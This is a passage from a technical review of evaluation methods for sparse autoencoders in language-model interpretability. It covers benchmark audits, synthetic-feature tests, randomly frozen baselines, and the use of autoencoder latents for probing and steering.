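To test whether better latents get higher scores, Chanin used synthetic activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark in which the true features are known. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs, ranked them by how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones, and compared that ranking with each metric's ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are reversed.

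| Metric | Setting | Rank correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature | 1, 4 or 16 latents | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| SCR | 10, 100 or 500 latents removed | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |
| TPP | 10, 100 or 500 latents removed | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |

TPP had almost no correlation with quality when 10 latents were removed. It correlated better when more latents were removed, but it also correlated with quality (at 0.42 to 0.75) when the classes were rare features that the dictionaries were too narrow to represent. TPP was therefore probably responding to something other than a clean match between latents and features.

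SCR's reliability depended partly on how many latents were removed. With at least 50 removed, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. With 10, the correlation between score and dictionary quality was about as high as for probing, and it was still positive with 20, the number used in SAEBench's main results. But even with 10, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin changed the synthetic data by making features fire more often or vary more in strength, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each of these tests used only five trained autoencoders. Changing the batch size used to train the classifiers, which should hardly matter, also changed the result considerably.

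Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics. The case against TPP is strong at every setting. The case against SCR is weaker with 10 or 20 latents, but a test that can rank a perfect dictionary below ordinary ones is a poor way to choose between designs. Researchers still use both metrics, including in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

Chanin could not run automated interpretability or RAVEL on synthetic activations, because they need real text or a real language model. The metrics that passed also miss errors in the decoder. When he shuffled the decoder directions of a trained autoencoder among its latents, both kinds of probing and automated interpretability scored practically the same as before, because they depend only on when latents fire. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Probing therefore needs to be paired with at least one test that depends on the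 decoder.

### Telling close variants apart

Most architectural work compares small changes, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in the number of prefix sizes sampled at each training step. He trained each version with three random seeds and split the variation in every score into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during a run.

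He counted 34 scores, including several settings of the same metric. Differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of them, a level that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of live latents. The other three are probing on 113 datasets with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and RAVEL's average. In standard probing with one latent, 71% of the variation came from the training seed and only 5% from the version.

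This means that a researcher who trained each version once and picked the highest score would often have picked a lucky seed. The other 27 scores may still be useful, because the four versions may have been about equally good at whatever those scores measure. The metrics also hardly agreed with one another on these close variants, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more different autoencoders in the training experiment.

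### What remains of Matryoshka's five wins

Two of Matryoshka's five wins, on SCR and TPP, rest on the metrics that failed.

| Metric | Result of the audit | Status of the win |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | Failed | Unsupported |
| TPP | Failed | Unsupported |
| RAVEL | Low noise, separates close variants | Stands |
| Sparse probing | Agrees with known features, but noisy with one latent | Uncertain |
| Absorption | Not audited | Stands, with unmeasured noise |

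The lead of hierarchical designs on SCR is probably not just noise. Karvonen and colleagues put it at 30–40%. The audited autoencoder scored about 0.26 with 20 latents removed, and even a 30% lead over that score would be about 0.08, well above the minimum reliable difference of about 0.03. It is less clear whether a higher SCR score means better latents.

RAVEL is now the best evidence on SAEBench that Matryoshka separates concepts better, although SAEBench's version covers only cities and Nobel Prize winners. Absorption fell roughly tenfold in the original Matryoshka experiments, which is probably too large a drop to be noise, but absorption is the one fault the nested loss was designed to prevent. Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing was narrow and would need confirmation on the 113 datasets.

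The audit also weakens some results from earlier sections. SCR and TPP scores were part of the evidence for Matryoshka's general quality and for the choice of prefix weights, and they accounted for some of the mixed results of end-to-end finetuning. These scores should now count for little in choosing a design.

SAEBench's fidelity rankings are more reliable, since reconstruction scores were the most stable in the audit. However, seven designs, three widths, six L0 targets and two models make 252 combinations, and the benchmark has 200-odd autoencoders, or roughly one training run per combination. A lead that persists across several L0 values is therefore more convincing than a lead at one.

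### How to compare two designs fairly

1. Train both designs on the same layer, with the same data, number of tokens and width. Tune the learning rate separately for each, and report the share of live latents. If many are dead in one design, fix its training before comparing anything else.
2. Cover L0 from 20 to 200, for instance with targets of 20, 40, 80 and 160. If a design misses a target, interpolate. A design that scores 0.70 at an L0 of 40 and 0.74 at 80 should score about 0.72 at 60, and that is the figure to compare with a rival measured at 60.
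3. Train at least three seeds of each design at each L0. Running the evaluation again on one autoencoder doesn't show how much a new training run would change the score.
4. Choose the metrics in advance. Reconstruction, probing on 113 datasets and RAVEL's average are the most reliable, though SAEBench's RAVEL data work only with Gemma-2-2B. Add absorption if it matters for the intended use, and leave out SCR and TPP.
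5. Calculate the minimum reliable difference for each metric, and treat any smaller gap as a tie.
6. Check whether the same design leads at most L0 values. Four values and five metrics make 20 comparisons, so on average one will pass a 95% test by chance even if the designs are equally good.

For averages over S runs of each autoencoder or design, the minimum reliable difference is:

```
t × s × √(2/S)
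```

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, pooled over both sides, and t is the 95% value of the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. Chanin states lower figures, 1.6s and 1.0s, but they don't follow from his formula. If the runs are separately trained autoencoders, s includes both training and evaluation noise, which is appropriate for a claim about a design.

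Suppose one autoencoder scores 0.02 higher than another on standard probing with one latent. The minimum reliable difference for single runs is 0.035, so this gap is too small to separate them. With three runs of each, the limit falls to about 0.02, which makes the result borderline, and with five it falls to about 0.013. On the 113 datasets, the limit is 0.004 with a single run of each, a fifth of the 0.02 gap. Switching to the larger test is therefore more effective than repeating the smaller one. These limits come from one Gemma Scope autoencoder, and the noise varied by up to a factor of about two among the four that Chanin tested, so it is worth measuring s again when a result is close.

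Comparing two designs at four L0 values with three seeds each requires 24 autoencoders. Scoring all of them on the original eight metrics would take about 44 hours on one consumer graphics card, based on SAEBench's estimate of 110 minutes each. Training takes more compute. Chanin's runs of 300 million tokens took around three hours each on a much faster data-centre GPU.

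## Tests with known features and with random baselines

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model represents, so a test on a real model cannot directly show how many of them a dictionary has found. Researchers can measure this on artificial activations, because they know every feature they put in. They can also train autoencoders with some weights held at or near random values and see whether the usual scores drop. Two papers from 2026 used these methods. On the same artificial data, one found that the Matryoshka design was the best at recovering features, while the other found that it was the worst.

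### An answer key with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features. Each feature has its own direction, which was initialized randomly. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour's is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

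The generator produces each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features.
2. It switches a feature on if its number is above a threshold. A threshold of 1.96, for example, switches a feature on in 2.5% of samples. The frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%.
3. It applies a hierarchy of 128 trees, which contain 10,880 of the features. A child feature stays on only if its parent is on, and only one of a parent's four children can be on at a time.
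4. It gives each active feature a strength, typically 4 to 5, and adds up the scaled directions. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

On average, 34 features are active. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature, to match dictionaries for language models, which are probably too narrow as well. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could run five random seeds per setting.

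They used two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures the decoder directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their absolute cosine similarities. A random dictionary would score about 0.15. F1 measures firing, by treating each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction:

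```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If a latent fires on 100 samples, 80 of which contain the feature, and the feature occurs in 120 samples altogether, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.

### Which designs recovered the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders with L0 between 15 and 45. Matryoshka had the best latents, with an F1 of up to 0.88 and an MCC of up to 0.78, but it reconstructed poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close on every measure and had almost identical F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25. The Matryoshka result broadly matches SAEBench, where Matryoshka also did well on several latent tests despite a weaker sparsity-fidelity frontier.

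Even an F1 of 0.88 leaves many errors. Changing L0 did not remove them, because a higher L0 increased recall but lowered precision. Logistic-regression probes, simple classifiers trained on the true labels, reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear classifier could detect these features. The comparison slightly favors the probes, since each had labels and its own tuned threshold, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

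The practical maximum for MCC is below 1. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a post by one of the benchmark's creators, reports that a 4,096-latent decoder trained on the true feature activations reached an MCC of only about 0.87. With too few latents, a decoder can reduce its squared error by hedging, even when the encoder is perfect. Matryoshka's 0.78 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

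The best setting can also differ between the two scores. In the 35 dictionaries that Chanin trained on this data for his benchmark audit, MCC stayed high as L0 rose, but in most designs F1 fell once L0 passed its best value.

Matryoshka SAEs scored worse at low L0, apparently because many latents died. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents on the error left by the whole dictionary, but a dead latent in the first prefix needs to reduce the much larger error left by that prefix alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss, which left fewer dead latents and improved the scores, especially at low L0.

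They also varied the strength of the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy and how often features fired. Matryoshka kept its lead on latent quality in these tests. The exception came when they varied how much a feature's strength changes between samples. As this variation grew, MCC rose in every design because strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while F1 fell because weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

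When the standard deviation of the strengths was high, plain L1 had the best MCC, and the researchers do not know why. The highest standard deviation they tried was 10, about twice the usual average strength. At that setting, roughly a third of the strengths would be negative and get set to zero, so this result is weak evidence for returning to L1.

### Matching pursuit: better reconstruction, worse latents

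A matching pursuit autoencoder picks its latents one at a time. Costa and co-workers adapted it in 2025 from an older algorithm. It has no separate encoder and uses the decoder directions for both jobs:

```
start:      r = x
each step:  pick the latent whose direction has the largest
            dot product with r, and subtract its contribution from r
stop:       after k steps; the reconstruction is everything subtracted
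```

Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 0). An ordinary encoder with these directions and k = 2 computes both dot products at once and gives the latents activations of 2 and 1.2, although the second is only interference. The reconstruction is (2.72, 0.96), with a squared error of 1.44. Matching pursuit picks the first latent and subtracts (2, 0), which leaves a residual of zero, so the second latent stays at zero.

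This should help most when features overlap a lot, and the method did have the best reconstruction in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. It also had no dead latents at any setting, but its MCC and F1 were poor.

To find out why, they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell, evidently because it was using the overlaps between directions to fit the remaining part of the activation.

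A rough calculation shows how this can work with meaningless directions. The best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a given vector in 768 dimensions, and about 0.24 in 256. A single step therefore removes about 2% of the vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and 6% in 256, and further steps can remove more by using other directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is why the simple linear encoder is so hard to outperform. Bricken and colleagues avoided iterative solvers partly because of a related worry.

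### The same explained variance from different dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler artificial data to test whether good reconstruction means a dictionary has found the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 independent features, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

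When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

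The 7–9% figure is less bad than it sounds because common features make up most of each activation. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all firings. About a third of the features occur less than once in 10,000 samples and together account for less than 0.2% of firings, so missing them adds almost nothing to the squared error. This doesn't explain the failure with equally common features.

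The data are also unusually hard for a linear encoder. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference gives more than 50 inactive features a dot product above 1, the typical strength of an active feature. In SynthSAEBench, interference would almost never reach that strength. The low recovery rates may therefore be weak evidence about language models.

Dictionaries of different designs recovered 8% and 43% of the features but had the same explained variance, so the reconstruction score alone would not have distinguished them.

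### Autoencoders with random parts

To test the usual scores on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions of each autoencoder:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the network learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
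- In the soft-frozen version, decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved. The autoencoder had therefore made most of its improvement in reconstruction without learning new directions.

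The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
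| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

RAVEL, the causal editing test, measures whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. In a separate automated interpretability test, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches fully trained autoencoders on every test, so their conclusion that the baselines match holds only if one picks the best baseline for each test. The soft-frozen baseline does as well as the trained autoencoder on editing but much worse on probing with five latents, where it beats guessing by 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the trained autoencoder. The frozen-decoder baseline nearly matches the trained autoencoder on probing with one latent but does badly on editing.

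The decoder baselines are also only partly random, because their encoders train freely. Interpretability and probing results depend only on when latents fire, so good results with a frozen decoder are not surprising. Freezing the encoder is the harsher test here, and it does show a difference, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction also leaves a lot of freedom. Adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction gives a vector of length 1 that satisfies the rule. Every soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting direction.

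The editing result is harder to explain away. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, even though the most a latent could learn of a perpendicular feature fell from 0.6 to about 0.3. RAVEL was one of the most repeatable tests in Chanin's audit, so it seems that a score can be repeatable and still be weak evidence that the decoder directions are right.

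The results from other layers are only weak evidence that random baselines match trained autoencoders, because the trained autoencoders scored little better there than an edit that changes nothing would. Such an edit should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, since it fails to change the intended fact but leaves the others intact. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and random baselines scored about the same.

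Across all layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the versions are equal.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights had similar interpretability scores and quality metrics to autoencoders fitted to trained transformers. The 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings" across a range of Pythia models. A random transformer's activations still depend on the tokens in the real text it receives,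 so latents that detect particular words could be easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

Chanin's audit cites the frozen-baseline result as complementary to its own findings. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. This is sensible, though it means training four autoencoders instead of one. If a paper claims that a new design finds better features, a wider gap over the design's own frozen versions would be more convincing than a slightly higher score.

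### Why do TopK and Matryoshka swap places?

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
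| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

These results conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's on Matryoshka, which beat JumpReLU and BatchTopK in their experiments but loses to both here. Plain TopK's first place here does not conflict with their results, because they did not test it.

Matryoshka comes last at L0 values of both 20 and 100. An L0 of 100 is about three times the true number of active features, but 20 is well inside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, so L0 alone does not explain the result.

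The difference in metrics could matter more. MCC pairs each latent with one feature and leaves out the unpaired features. An average over all 16,384 features includes them, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents with an MCC of 0.78 would score only about 0.3. In a narrow dictionary, mixing features can also raise this average. A latent that points along one of four perpendicular features has similarities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 with them, an average of 0.25, while a latent that mixes all four equally has a similarity of 0.5 with each.

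But TopK's 0.83 can't come from a dictionary that narrow. With four times as many features as latents, the average would be only about 0.5 even if the features were mixed equally. Either Korznikov and colleagues used much wider dictionaries or they averaged over latents instead of features. They say only that the hyperparameters match those of their toy experiment, which had 3,200 latents.

Differences in training are another possible cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 200 million samples and gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss. Korznikov and colleagues don't report the training length or the auxiliary losses alongside their SynthSAEBench results. Without Matryoshka's own auxiliary loss, more of its latents would probably have died at k = 20, and a wider dictionary could have made this worse.

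The gap between TopK and BatchTopK also suggests a training problem. At k = 20, BatchTopK explains ten percentage points less variance than TopK, although it had slightly lower error on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK can usually keep nearly the same latents active as TopK, so poor training is a more likely cause of such a large gap than the rule itself. Matryoshka uses BatchTopK's activation function and would have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues instead attribute the gap to TopK's strict limit, which they think leaves less room for alternative solutions.

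In the sparse-transformer test of transcoders, by an overlapping team, Matryoshka also matched the known directions worst, and TopK matched them best. But exactly eight neurons were active on every token in that test, which is ideal for TopK because it activates a fixed number of latents per token.

Neither paper explains the reversal. The obvious experiment is to train plain TopK with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's settings and score all the designs with both metrics, at 4,096 and 16,384 latents. So far, Matryoshka's lead on known features has been shown only for narrow dictionaries trained with a suitable auxiliary loss, and we don't know whether plain TopK would beat it there.

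Frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one on Gemma-2-2B. This doesn't justify Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's lead is an artefact of simplified data. If the tests on Gemma can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one, they also can't show that TopK failed to find Gemma's features.

### What synthetic data cannot show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. This reasoning is sound if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways, but nobody knows which settings for overlap, correlation or hierarchy would match real activations. The results on the 100-dimensional toy data show how much the number of dimensions alone can matter.

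Success on the benchmark is even less conclusive. Its features are single directions, almost unrelated to one another, whereas in a language model, related concepts may have related directions and some concepts may span several dimensions. The synthetic features also have no meaning in words, and no later layers use them, so the benchmark cannot test whether people can interpret a latent or whether removing it changes a model's behaviour.

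A fixed benchmark also creates a risk of overfitting. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly modified a Matryoshka autoencoder and tested it on SynthSAEBench. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, equal to the score of the supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with a high k and lower it gradually. Another, taken from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, refined the encoder's first estimate in a few extra steps. With too many refinement steps, the autoencoder explained more variance but matched the true features less well, as also happened with matching pursuit.

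The improvements have not clearly carried over to language models. At the original step size, the refined encoder seemed to break when trained on a language model's activations, and at smaller step sizes its effect was hard to distinguish from noise in SAEBench. The post's author suspects that Claude partly optimised for this one synthetic model, and plans to test the changes on a set of models with different properties.

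## Using the latents: probing, steering and unlearning

Researchers use latents to detect concepts in a model's activations (probing), push its output towards a concept (steering) and remove knowledge from the model (unlearning). They can also do each task with a simpler method that needs no dictionary. Most studies compare one kind of autoencoder with the simpler method, so they are little help in choosing between designs. One design could be clearly better than the others even if all of them perform worse than the simpler method.

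### Probing under difficult conditions

An ordinary probe predicts a concept from the whole activation, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe uses only a few latents. If those latents match meaningful concepts, the SAE probe should be less likely to overfit, which ought to help when labels are scarce or unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They passed the activation at the last token of each text through a published autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. The main results are for JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B.

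The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

With many autoencoders to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on some datasets by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset and recorded its test score, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

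To test harder conditions, the researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because flipped labels make validation scores unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in this test, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

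SAE probes also often generalised worse to eight altered datasets. In one, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the altered version contained French translations of the texts. The best latent's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 because it fired on the English phrase but not the French one. The latent was easy to describe but narrower than the concept the researchers wanted.

These results conflict with earlier positive ones, and the choice of baseline seems to explain part of the conflict. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a subset of their datasets, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. After they added an ordinary probe that learns how to weight the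 tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that another positive result, from Gallifant and colleagues, also relied on last-token baselines.

Google DeepMind also reported negative results in 2025 on detecting harmful intent with sparse autoencoders, and gave its work on them lower priority. It continued some of that work, releasing Gemma Scope 2 the same year.

### Do newer designs probe better?

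Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, using SAEBench's autoencoders with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they averaged the AUC of 16-latent probes over the datasets and kept the best result across L0 values. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the spread around it was much larger than the improvement.

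This is weak evidence that the designs are equally good. A trend across eight release dates is hard to detect, and a design's age is a poor stand-in for its quality. Matryoshka could be better than the rest even with no trend among the other seven. But the result does suggest that any gain from newer architectures is small for this purpose.

Sparsity had a clearer effect. Among the Gemma Scope autoencoders, those with a higher L0 produced better probes, while width mattered little. Anyone choosing a published dictionary for probing should therefore check its L0 before its activation function. Switching to a transcoder may not help either, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that pruned neurons matched or beat eight transcoders on the same 113 tasks.

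### How steering works and what it competes with

To steer with a latent, an experimenter adds its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

```
x_steered = x + α · m · d
```

Here d is the decoder direction, m is a typical scale such as the latent's highest recorded activation, and α is a steering factor. If m is 50 and α is 0.8, the experimenter adds 40d at every token. A small factor may have no visible effect, and a large one can make the model repeat itself.

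Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from the automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. An AI judge rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The benchmark also has a detection test, in which each method must tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. These are averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

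| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

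Difference in means is about the simplest method that uses activations. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoder on both tests using at most 144 labelled examples per concept.

The autoencoder's average steering score of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six got above 0 on all three ratings, since any response that did so scores at least 1.

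The dictionary's poor detection score is partly a labelling problem. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a fairly good detector, but choosing by automatic description picked the wrong latent. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the latents chosen with labelled examples.

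Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The mismatch between detection and steering is larger for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it.

AxBench tested only JumpReLU autoencoders, so its results can't be used to rank the designs. In its tests, this set of autoencoders, with the latent descriptions used, performed worse than simple baselines.

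### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If good detectors can be poor for steering, it makes sense to choose latents by what they do to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a cheap way to do this:

1. Compare the latent's decoder direction with the model's output weights, and list the 20 tokens that it most directly promotes.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly.
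3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest. The output score is its probability, multiplied by a factor that falls from about 1 as its rank gets worse.

They also measured an input score, which is how often the tokens that activate a latent are among those it promotes. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable factor made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores appeared mostly in the last third of the model.

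Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B using only latents with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement they describe. Even without selection, their scores were well above those in AxBench, and at layer 31 this difference makes up three quarters of the total gain, so something else in their steering procedure must have helped. Selection also changes the test, because each AxBench concept has its own latent and dropping a latent drops its concept. The LoRA and prompting scores still cover all 500 concepts, including any that are hard for every method.

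In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels, using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches on each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

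On several sites, the steering scores came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting was still better. But the LoRA figure comes from different concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics than on the original descriptions, as prompting did. Keeping the best matches is also an easier test than AxBench's. It shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind needs a good latent for that concept.

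Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Latents that closely matched a human topic label still mostly steered towards that topic. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' emphasis on output effects. Matching latents to human labels may already screen out many that steer poorly, which could explain the modest difference. The latents chosen this way steered better than random ones, even under their original automatic descriptions.

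Feature splitting may also spread a concept over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to select them for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so adding these split latents to the selection may help.

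### Does the design matter for steering?

Adding a decoder direction to steer a model doesn't use the encoder. Two designs can therefore steer differently only if they learn different directions, or if the way their latents fire leads an experimenter to choose or scale them differently. Absorption mainly damages the encoder, so it should harm detection more than steering. Hedging mixes other features into the decoder direction, so it should harm both. Matryoshka's advantage on absorption may therefore not carry over to steering, though none of the steering studies here tests this.

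The broadest comparison of designs is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They trained 90 autoencoders, each with 16,000 latents, covering five designs (ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), six sparsity levels and three language models. They then scored 100 latents from each one on AxBench's steering test.

Autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores were only slightly better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder was better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, but absent or slightly negative above 500. Each sparsity level combined autoencoders from three language models, so differences between the models could explain some of these results.

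Wang and colleagues also tried a new way to select latents. They amplified each one after a neutral opening and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed, in either direction. Unlike the output score, this doesn't check which tokens the latent promotes. The average steering scores were:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
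| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Based on these averages, the gain over the output score is about 30%. The paper's headline figure is 52.5%, perhaps because it averages the percentage gains of individual autoencoders. The researchers also tried selections of several sizes, some with only a few latents, and kept whichever steered best. This probably inflates the gain over using no selection.

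Among the five designs, BatchTopK had the largest and most consistent improvement from selection. This is only a weak reason to try it, because improvement is measured from each autoencoder's own starting score, so a design that starts badly has more room to improve. Each combination of design, sparsity and model also had only one training run.

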